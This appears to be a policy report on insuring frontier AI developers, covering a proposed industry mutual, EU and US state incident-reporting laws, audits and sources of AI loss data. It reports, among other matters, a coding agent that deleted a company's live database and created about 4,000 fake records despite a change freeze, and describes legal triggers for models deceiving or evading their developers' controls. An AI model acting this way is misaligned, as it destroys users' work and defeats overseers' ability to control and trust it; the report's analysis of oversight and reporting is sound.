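The Price-Anderson pool can raise $15 billion because it has 95 reactors to draw on. Five AI developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match it, and at least one, Anthropic, has the cash. Comparing members would be harder than raising the money. INPO can compare a nuclear plant with dozens of others, many with similar equipment. With only five members, an unusual incident rate might reflect poor safety, different customers or chance, and it would be hard to tell which. The members might also share a weakness, in which case they would all need the money at the same time. Trout accepts that pooling does little to spread such risks, and defends the mutual mainly as a way of making somebody work to prevent them.

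Competition is another obstacle. When the utilities founded INPO, most of them had a local monopoly, so they could show one another how they ran their plants without losing customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and a log that explains why a model failed could also reveal how its developer trained it. An article for Oxford Law Blogs (2025) responds that many of the largest American law firms insure one another although they compete fiercely. It proposes making every frontier developer liable for part of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them can't pay for, which would give them a stake in one another's safety. The law firms are an encouraging precedent, but they risk less by sharing information, since a file on a missed filing deadline, for example, contains few trade secrets.

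Developers may be more willing to cooperate than this suggests. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. But a testing body wouldn't need its members' loss records, and developers might agree to one because it would require less of them.

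Competitors who meet to set standards also risk breaking antitrust law. Trout points to the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a new developer. Exchanging loss data to set premiums looks like ordinary insurance business, but an agreement that no member would release a certain kind of model might not, and a mutual that took safety seriously would sometimes want such an agreement. Trout suggests that the government could signal that it won't challenge the arrangement.

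The members might also prefer low standards. Under the law of negligence, a developer usually owes damages only if it took too little care, and courts often judge that by industry practice. Suppose the mutual's researchers find a better way to contain an agent. If one member adopts it, a victim's lawyer can ask why the others didn't. A mutual that insures all of them could save money if none of them used the method, even if it would prevent much harm. Trout recognises the problem and recommends strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The mutual would then save money only by preventing harm or by disputing who caused it.

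No version of the mutual could pay for the worst cases. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about a thousand times what the whole Price-Anderson system can raise. An insurer facing a loss on that scale would go bankrupt long before paying in full, so the risk of such a loss has little effect on its premiums. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds for risks that traditional insurance cannot cover. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, since such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market and buyers of AI bonds would know far less about the models than the developers do.

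Weil proposes concentrating on the smaller accidents that insurers can afford to cover, because the same precautions, such as better containment and closer monitoring of agents, should also make extreme accidents less likely. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened. That would give developers a reason to prevent disasters too large for anyone to pay for. But it would also give them a new reason not to disclose near misses, and the mutual's peer reviews depend on that disclosure.

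## AI incident-reporting laws: what must be reported and who may read it

A mutual insurer for frontier developers does not exist yet, but governments can demand developers' records without one. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain failures to a public authority. This duty applies whether the developer or an insurer pays for the damage, so the laws could in principle restore some of the information that outsiders lose when developers insure themselves. How much they restore depends on which failures must be reported and who may read the reports.

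### Two duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act creates two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models.

Under both duties, an incident is serious if something goes wrong with an AI system and leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "indirectly" broadly. If software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the harm to the patient counts, even though the doctor made the diagnosis.

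According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, an annotated text of the law, a provider must report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Examples of such changes in the draft guidance include overwriting training data and modifying log files.

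Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted a few weeks earlier, postponed most of the other rules for high-risk systems, including most of those that determine which systems are high-risk. These rules now start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Until then, Article 73 probably has little effect, because its duty falls on providers of high-risk systems and most of the rules for identifying those systems do not yet apply. Most systems already on the market when the postponed rules start will come under them only if their design later changes significantly.

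The reporting duty for general-purpose models is further along. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Article 55* requires providers to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain enforcement powers a year later, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

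The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out the details. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. Signatories have between 2 and 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the report must contain, including a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, a root cause analysis and any corrective action. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

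The Commission published a standard form for these reports on November 4, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, 2025). According to the Commission, a developer does not admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

### California's definition and its two copies

The three American laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

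The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. In the first, someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury. The second is a loss of control over the model that leads to death or injury. The third is a "catastrophic risk" that materialises. In the fourth, the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The deception doesn't have to hurt anyone, so this is the closest the law comes to requiring reports of near misses.

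A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or the equivalent of a crime such as murder or theft; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

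The report can be very brief. It includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million. That is less than 0.001% of the cash Anthropic held at the time of its IPO filing, so fear of the state's attorney general and of bad publicity will probably do more than the fine to make developers report. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also report but face no penalty under the law.

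New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amendments bring the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that legislators also won a looser trigger, which requires a developer to report once it reasonably believes an incident has occurred. In California, where the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that spent three months working out whether it had lost control of a model could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident.

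Reports in New York go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The same department supervises New York's insurance companies, so it already employs people who are familiar with loss data. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's power to make rules under the Act as broad, which might let it ask for more information than the law lists. For now, a report contains the same four items as in California, as set out by IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works.

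Illinois followed in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds are close to those in the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Illinois also requires annual audits, which the other two states do not.

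| | EU: high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU: models with systemic risk (Article 55) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of the systems | Providers of the models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights | The same | Death or injury after misuse of weights or loss of control; catastrophe; dangerous deception of the developer | Close to California's | Close to California's |
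| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some developers | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
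| Contents | Initial report, then a complete one | Timeline, harm, root cause, corrective action | Four short items | The same four items | Probably much the same |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and security | The same | Exempt from public-records requests | Not settled by the California template alone | At least some reports exempt from public disclosure |
| Maximum penalty | Set by each country; the AI Office can fine developers it supervises | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
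| Start | August 2026, but most high-risk rules wait until December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

The New York penalties come from eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, and the Illinois penalties come from *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

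### A hospital supplier loses its records

An invented accident shows how these triggers work. A hospital equipment supplier uses an AI agent to tidy up its stock database. A frontier developer built both the agent and the model behind it. The agent deletes the order history, the stock records and the backups. The hospitals find other suppliers in time, so nobody is hurt, but lost sales and rebuilding the records cost the company $40 million.

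In California the developer has nothing to report. Nobody tampered with the model's weights, and nobody died or was injured. Deleted records can count as property, because the law includes intangible property, but the loss is only 4% of the $1 billion that would make it a catastrophe. New York and Illinois use much the same definitions, so the 72-hour deadline doesn't start there either.

If a missing delivery had injured one patient, the developer might have had to report a loss of control, although the law doesn't define that phrase. A lawyer could argue that the supplier had given the agent permission to delete files, so it was never out of control. If the same fault had destroyed the records of 26 such suppliers, the damage would have reached $1.04 billion. The developer would then have had to decide whether that was one incident or 26, and whether the agent had evaded anyone's control.

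The EU is more likely to hear about the incident. Article 73 probably doesn't apply, since an agent that manages stock is unlikely to count as high-risk. But if the model has systemic risk, the developer has to report serious harm to property. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which uses the same definition, treats damage as serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. Wiped records seem to meet that test, provided that the EU also treats records as property.

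A supplier that a hospital can't do without might count as critical infrastructure, which would cut the deadline to two days. The draft guidance lists the loss of essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, as an irreversible disruption if nobody can reliably reconstruct them. A surviving backup could therefore keep the loss from counting as irreversible.

| Regime | Does the developer have to report? | What could change the answer |
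|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Probably not | The agent performs a high-risk task, once those rules apply |
| EU, Article 55 | Probably, within 15 days | Two days if the supplier is critical infrastructure; perhaps no report if it can restore the records |
| California | No | An injury through loss of control, damage above $1 billion, or dangerous deception of the developer |
| New York | No | Much the same as California |
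| Illinois | No | Much the same as California |

Even in the EU, the deadline starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer may not find out, because the supplier might blame a contractor or restore what it can without complaining. To address this, the Code requires signatories to watch the news and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report problems.

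### What an actuary would still lack

An actuary who relied on the American reports would never know that the accident had happened. The $1 billion threshold is far above the level at which even an excess insurer starts to pay attention. In the earlier example of two self-insured firms, which assumed a Pareto distribution and a minimum claim of $100,000, the chance that a claim exceeds $1 billion is

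(100,000/1,000,000,000)^1.5 = 1 in 1,000,000

The two firms together had 640 claims a year. On these assumptions, a regulator told only about losses above $1 billion would expect one report roughly every 1,600 years. The firms' excess insurer, which covered losses above $10 million, would expect about two claims every three years. One claim in 8,000 would reach $40 million.

The report to the AI Office would be much more useful. It would arrive years sooner and explain how the agent came to delete the backups, which is the kind of information the anesthesia reviewers found in insurers' files. It would be less reliable on cost, because the supplier's lawsuit might last for years after the incident is "resolved". Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with any systemic risk. The car claim in Friedland's textbook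 ended up at more than three times the first estimate, and a developer's estimate within weeks of an accident could be just as inaccurate.

Counting reports would not give a frequency either. Neither the state reports nor the Future of Life Institute's list of what the EU report must contain includes the number of queries or hours of use, so there is no exposure to divide by. The Code also allows a developer to combine several similar incidents in one report if they happen close together. If the same fault hit ten suppliers in a fortnight, the developer could file one report covering all ten, and an actuary who counted reports would miss the kind of correlated loss that worries insurers most.

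Near misses are mostly absent too. If the supplier had kept a backup on another server, the agent would have made the same mistake, but the supplier would have lost only an afternoon. The Code includes near misses in its glossary, but its deadlines apply only to serious incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm.

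Wei and Heim also put the policy goal first among the seven design choices they identify for a reporting system, and that goal explains much of what is missing from California's reports. The reports go to a disaster agency, which needs a quick warning about a possible catastrophe but doesn't need an estimate of annual losses. A form with four items is reasonable for that purpose, but it was unlikely to produce good loss data as well.

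### Who may read the reports

SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from California's Public Records Act, so an outsider who requests one won't get it. Officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after seriously considering trade secrets and security. The law does not list insurers, auditors or researchers as recipients. They will have to rely on an anonymized, aggregated summary that the Office of Emergency Services must produce each year starting January 1, 2027. The summary will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

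Illinois plans a similar summary from January 2028, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the summary must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. New York's new office will also issue annual reports, according to the magazine Government Technology, though these may cover the developers in general more than incidents.

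As of early December 2026, the deadline for California's first summary had not arrived, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. The first summaries may well contain very few incidents, or none. If incidents occur at random, even a year with none is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to three a year, which would be appalling for events this serious.

In Europe, Article 78 of the EU AI Act (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu) requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests in whatever they receive, and to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Deletion makes sense for privacy and security, but an actuary would want those records for decades. Neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires an annual public summary, so outsiders in Europe may learn even less than those in California.

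Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office now supervises many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which would include the hospital supplier's agent. When it investigates a system, it can inspect the developer's premises, copy its records and order it to keep data. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors, who could see a great deal. However, the information may be used only to enforce the Act, which presumably rules out using it to set insurance premiums. The AI Office must publish its decisions against developers, including the developer's name and the main content of the decision, so a serious breach could eventually become public.

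| | Incident report | Government summary | Another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Only if the developer shares it | Yes, in the American states | Can make disclosure a condition of cover |
| Auditor | Only with authority or the developer's permission | Yes, in the American states | Appointment by the AI Office, or an Illinois audit |
| Safety researcher | Only if the developer shares it | Yes, in the American states | Published enforcement decisions in the EU |

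An insurer is in the best position of the three, because California's exemption limits what the state must release, and the developer can still share its own copy. An insurer could demand every report from the past five years before quoting a price. A self-insured developer has no reason to accept such a demand, even though outsiders need this access most when a developer insures itself.

### The argument over secrecy

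The California legislature had to justify the exemption, because the state's constitution protects public access to official records. It said that releasing a report might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. In the hospital supplier's case, an accurate account of how the agent got permission to wipe the backups would help anyone who wanted to make it happen again, and other customers might need weeks to fix the weakness.

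Developers also have secrets worth protecting, such as the training methods that an analysis of an agent's failure could reveal. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the EU's reasons for confidentiality, which include protecting trade secrets and national security and the need for "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

The argument about candour is harder to assess. In aviation, pilots volunteer their reports, and in return NASA keeps their names secret and the FAA usually waives penalties. The AI laws make reporting compulsory and penalise failure to report, so governments have less need to coax developers. But a developer still has to judge whether it "lost control" of a model, and its short and plain statement of the incident can contain very little detail. If every report became public at once, developers would have a stronger motive to interpret the law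 narrowly and write as little as possible. SB 53 doesn't stop a victim's lawyer from seeking the report from the developer in a lawsuit, so developers already have some reason to be guarded.

Most of these reasons support delaying publication or removing some details much better than they support permanent secrecy. A weakness is less dangerous to describe once every customer has fixed it. A competitor learns little from the date of an accident, its cost and the number of people it affected. California already lets a developer black out trade secrets and security details when it publishes its safety framework, the plan it must write for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The legislature could have applied the same method to incident reports.

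Developers can also abuse a right to secrecy. Oxford Law Blogs acknowledges that trade secrecy claims make the AI Act harder to enforce. An authority has to spend time examining each claim, and the developer usually knows far more than the authority does about what a competitor could learn from a document.

Secrecy also harms others who face the same danger. Another hospital supplier that uses the same agent would badly want to know what happened, just as TWA's crew would have wanted to know about United's near miss in 1974. Article 78 still lets European authorities issue warnings. So they have good reason to withhold the technical details of a weakness that can still be exploited, but little reason to withhold how many accidents there were and what they cost. Anonymity is a more serious obstacle to publishing those totals, as it would be for the proposed mutual, because there are so few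 frontier developers that readers might identify them.

### The audits in Illinois

From January 1, 2028, the Illinois law requires every large frontier developer to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer still chooses the auditor and presumably pays the fee, so Weil's complaint about developers that hire their own referees applies too.

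Accounts of what the auditor must examine differ. Crowell & Moring describe an audit of the models' risks and the measures against them. Carahsoft describes a narrower check of whether the developer complies with its own safety framework, and Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes a check of whether it complies with the law. These could all be partial descriptions of the same audit, but the emphasis affects what the auditor would catch. Suppose a framework promises to test each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but doesn't cover agents that delete customers' files. An auditor who checked only compliance with the framework could give the developer a clean report even if its agent had wiped out the hospital supplier's records that year.

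The sources also disagree about how much the public will see. Crowell & Moring report that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give the state a full copy on request. Carahsoft and the Senate Democrats mention a redacted version of the report itself, which could be far more informative than a summary, depending on how much the developer removes. According to Skadden, the developer must keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years, so it should still exist if an investigator later asks for it.

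A company's financial auditor gives an opinion on figures that the company publishes. The Illinois auditor will have no comparable accident figures to check, because the law doesn't appear to require developers to publish any. An auditor with access to internal logs could still usefully compare them with the reports the developer sent to the state and look for incidents that it should have reported but didn't. Whether auditors do this will probably depend on the standards they adopt, and there is little settled practice for auditing frontier AI.

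An insurer could ask for the full audit report before selling a policy, instead of waiting for the public version. An audit shows how well a developer manages its risks at one time, which can help an actuary choose between two developers or set a prior estimate. But it can't replace a record of what went wrong afterwards.

### Washington and Amodei's proposal

The state laws may not last in their present form. Government Technology reported in December 2025 that President Trump had signed an executive order to limit states' power to regulate AI, with federal broadband money at risk for states that did not comply. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York and Illinois both went ahead with theirs after he signed it. Congress could override them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Hoodline,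 there was still a gap left by federal inaction when Illinois lawmakers passed their bill.

The states have also prepared for a federal law. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then follow that rule instead. The federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send reports to California. If most developers followed the federal rule, the state's annual summary could be nearly empty, and outsiders would depend on whatever the federal government chose to publish. Illinois has a similar arrangement, which also covers the audits, according to Morrison Foerster. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

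Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined much stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier developers' laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

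Evaluators inside a laboratory could learn about near misses that would not appear on any incident form. The nuclear regulator's resident inspectors already work inside nuclear plants, and the public can read most of their reports. If AI evaluators reported only to the government, insurers and independent researchers would benefit much less from their work, although the government might act sooner on what they found.

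David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The phrase usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. The criticism has some merit. If compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million, but only about 0.04% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The state laws reduce the problem by keeping their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

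Anthropic would also have to give the evaluators access. If a government chose and paid them, the risk of capture would be lower than in Illinois, where developers hire the auditors.

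## Building AI loss data without the developers' claims files

Under the reporting laws, outsiders will hear about a few very serious incidents but get no measure of exposure, so anyone who wants to price or study ordinary AI failures needs other data. Because no systematic claims histories for AI agents exist yet, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, uses records from neighbouring fields. It draws on cyber claims to see which costs follow an incident and on engineers' reports of software failures to see what goes wrong. It uses these records to check the size of losses, not to estimate how often agents fail.

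That restraint is sensible, because severity carries over from one field to another much better than frequency does. Trout and colleagues point out that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does it. But insurers cannot use records of employees' mistakes to work out how often chatbots make similar ones.

### Incidents in the news

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures. People submit reports, mostly from the press, and editors group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news coverage around the world.

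Both miss failures that journalists miss. Even the company using an agent may not notice a failure, because an agent can produce plausible but wrong results without crashing. The bias also changes over time, because growing interest in AI brings in more reports while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing and is by far the larger effect.

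Public incident databases rarely record what an incident cost, and they include harms that nobody could sue over, so they are more useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong than as a source of loss data. For example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database and created about 4,000 fake records, despite instructions to freeze all changes. An underwriter who reads about that case knows to ask the next customer about backups.

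### A ratio of incidents to usage

Trout and colleagues tried to make up for the missing exposure by comparing the growth of incidents with the growth of usage. They built an index for each, setting each series to 1 in 2023 where they had the data and then averaging:

| Index | What goes into it | Value in 2025 (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AI Incident Database entries; OpenAI's moderation figures; Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports; lawsuits over generative AI | 3.77 |
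| Usage | Gemini and ChatGPT users; ChatGPT messages; text processed by models; business spending on access to models, counted twice | 19.26 |

The ratio in 2025 was therefore

3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196

or about 80% lower than in 2023. Leaving out any one series gives a figure between 0.11 and 0.31, so the fall doesn't depend on a single source.

The fall in the recorded failure rate might still be due to underreporting. If the sources captured one failure in 20 in 2023 but only one in 100 in 2025, the true failure rate would have hardly changed. That would be a steep drop in reporting, but not an absurd one for a technology that many offices came to treat as routine in those two years.

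The incident index also combines very different things. A copyright suit counts as much as a suit over a death, and a banned account may represent harm that the company prevented. The analysts left out one bulk removal of shared links by OpenAI, which made up more than 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative in 2024. That was reasonable, but the size of the removal shows how much a change in company policy can move the count.

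Only one comparison uses incidents and usage from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio of incidents to messages fell by only about an eighth. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had become better at detecting violations. If they are right, half of the series in the incident index depend partly on how hard the developers look for incidents.

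The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did the analysis, benefits if AI looks insurable. But the paper acknowledges that three annual figures can't establish a trend, and warns that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, while in 2025 a solar company sued Google over false statements in its AI search results that allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If incidents per use fell to a fifth and the average cost rose fivefold, the expected loss would stay the same.

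### What cyber insurers kept to themselves

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents and near misses, so that they have data on costs as well as counts. Each entry would give the type of system, the model behind it, the harm, the estimated loss and, where known, the root cause. The proposed entries don't include exposure, so the paper suggests that insurers ask model providers how much each customer uses their models. The usage figures needed to calculate loss rates would then come from the same few developers that may be keeping their own losses private.

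The pool would also depend on who buys insurance, so its claims would come mainly from businesses that use AI or build products on somebody else's model. A self-insured developer would contribute only if it wanted to. Cyber claims data seems to have a similar gap. Verisk's *Four Ways Aggregated Cyber Data Can Help the London Market* cites an estimate by AM Best, a ratings agency, of about 18,000 claims in 2019. AM Best thought the figure might be too low, partly because captives and insurers outside the standard market wrote some of the cover. Policies and reporting were also inconsistent, so nobody can tell how many claims the captives accounted for.

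Cyber insurers took a long time to pool even the claims they had. In 2002, California passed a law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that most early cyber policies covered only such breaches because they were the only kind of incident with some data. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that officials and companies at a government meeting in 2012 hoped insurers would use their claims data to work out which defences were effective.

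Cyber insurers mostly kept their claims data to themselves because competitors could have used it to set better prices. American antitrust law allowed them to share it. Then ransomware claims, from attacks in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surged in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not expected the surge, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

In June 2021, seven large insurers set up CyberAcuView, a jointly owned company that pools and analyses their cyber data, Carrier Management reported. One of them was Liberty Mutual, whose health plan had fought Vermont to the Supreme Court to avoid handing over medical claims. The two positions are consistent because a pool's owners decide who sees the data. Verisk's *Cyber Data Exchange* (2020) describes another pool, in which companies see summaries only of the kinds of data they report themselves. Like the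 airlines' pools, it excludes anyone with no data to contribute, including auditors and safety researchers. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Data* (2025) still says that cyber insurers have historically lacked in-house data.

Trout and colleagues hope AI insurers will cooperate sooner. A chatbot's error rate is less sensitive than the details of a cyberattack because it can't help a hacker or identify a customer. They also argue that insurers gain little by hoarding data that loses its value within months. But an insurer might equally conclude that such data isn't worth the cost of collecting.

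Insurers would first have to recognise which claims involve AI. In March 2026 more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in policies that didn't mention AI. Cyber insurance had the same problem until the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. Lloyd's of London then required property reinsurance contracts to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly by 2020, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). American regulators also made insurers report their cyber premiums and number of claims, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). An equivalent form for AI would be cheap and would produce a national count of AI claims. But it would count fewer losses as insurers exclude AI from more policies, and Allen notes that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so.

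### Findings that nobody writes down

A pool of loss data can't contain what the claims files leave out. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators about what happens after a cyberattack. The attacked company usually calls a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators. This makes it harder for someone suing the company to obtain the findings, because American law often protects what consultants tell a lawyer who needs their help to give legal advice.

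Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly told them not to write a final report. Insurers were paying for the investigation but almost never received written findings, and one compared the process to "a game of telephone". Instead, insurers got a phone call, or slides they weren't allowed to photograph.

Insurers had reasons not to demand frank reports. They would also have to pay if customers sued the company, so a frank report could cost them money, and an insurer that demanded one might lose business. Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information. Lawyers gave the interviewers a better reason for caution when they said that early theories are often wrong, though this only justifies delaying a report, not never writing one. In one case, a chief executive blamed the IT director's hacked computer,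 but timestamps showed that the attack had started earlier.

Insurers' claims records therefore often don't show which safeguards a company had in place when it was attacked. An AI developer with full commercial cover could easily get the same legal advice, so buying insurance would not guarantee outsiders records like the anesthesia files.

Some American courts have begun to doubt that these reports deserve protection, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*. The law firm suggests that companies consider managing who receives updates on an investigation and how, so these doubts may lead companies to put even less in writing. Schwarcz and colleagues would protect the investigation whether or not a lawyer ran it, and in return would require companies to disclose specified technical facts. American air accident law similarly distinguishes facts from conclusions.

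### Two federal channels

Confidential reports to the government might avoid some of these problems. Trout and colleagues would put their proposed aviation-style database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers, their customers, insurers and individual employees could all report to it. Employees' reports matter most when a developer insures itself, because an engineer could describe a near miss that the company preferred to keep quiet.

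NIST doesn't regulate AI developers, so unlike the aviation regulator, it has no penalties to waive in return for a report. The paper itself expresses doubt that developers will volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputation, and it calls for governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

The US government's AI Action Plan also recommended a centre where companies could share information about AI threats to critical infrastructure. By July 2026 the effort appeared to have stalled, and Congress had repeatedly allowed the law supporting such centres to lapse. Even a working centre would have done little for most businesses that use AI agents, since they don't run critical infrastructure.

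### Test scores in place of claims

Insurers could also test a system before it causes any losses. Trout and colleagues suggest a pricing formula that multiplies the probability of failure, its severity and the system's usage, then adjusts for the type of system, the industry and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once. Insurers would estimate the probability from performance evaluations, which test the system on the tasks it will face at work. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, would show how severe a failure could be.

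An invented example shows where this gets difficult. A customer-service agent makes 5 serious errors in 10,000 test tasks and handles a million real tasks a year, so the insurer expects 500 serious errors. If one error in 100 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000, the expected loss is

500 × 1/100 × $20,000 = $100,000

If one error in ten leads to a claim, the expected loss is $1 million. The figure of 500 errors comes from the test, but only experience with real customers can show what fraction of errors lead to claims. Rare failures are even harder to estimate. An agent that made no errors in 10,000 tasks could still make up to 300 a year, at the 95% confidence level.

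Car safety research shows how to check whether test results predict real losses. Trout and colleagues cite a study that compared IIHS side-impact ratings, which are based on laboratory crash tests, with deaths in real crashes. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI agents. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn during a first stage of frequent audits which tests predict claims and which precautions reduce losses, so for now those links are mostly assumptions.

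The paper's evidence from cyber insurance is suggestive at best. The most successful quarter of cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the least successful quarter, and the gap widened during the ransomware surge. The paper attributes this to careful selection and supervision of customers. But it groups insurers by the outcome it is explaining, so luck alone would produce a gap, and probably a wider one in a bad year. It also cites a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by 250% across the economy, but the insured companies may have been more careful to begin with.

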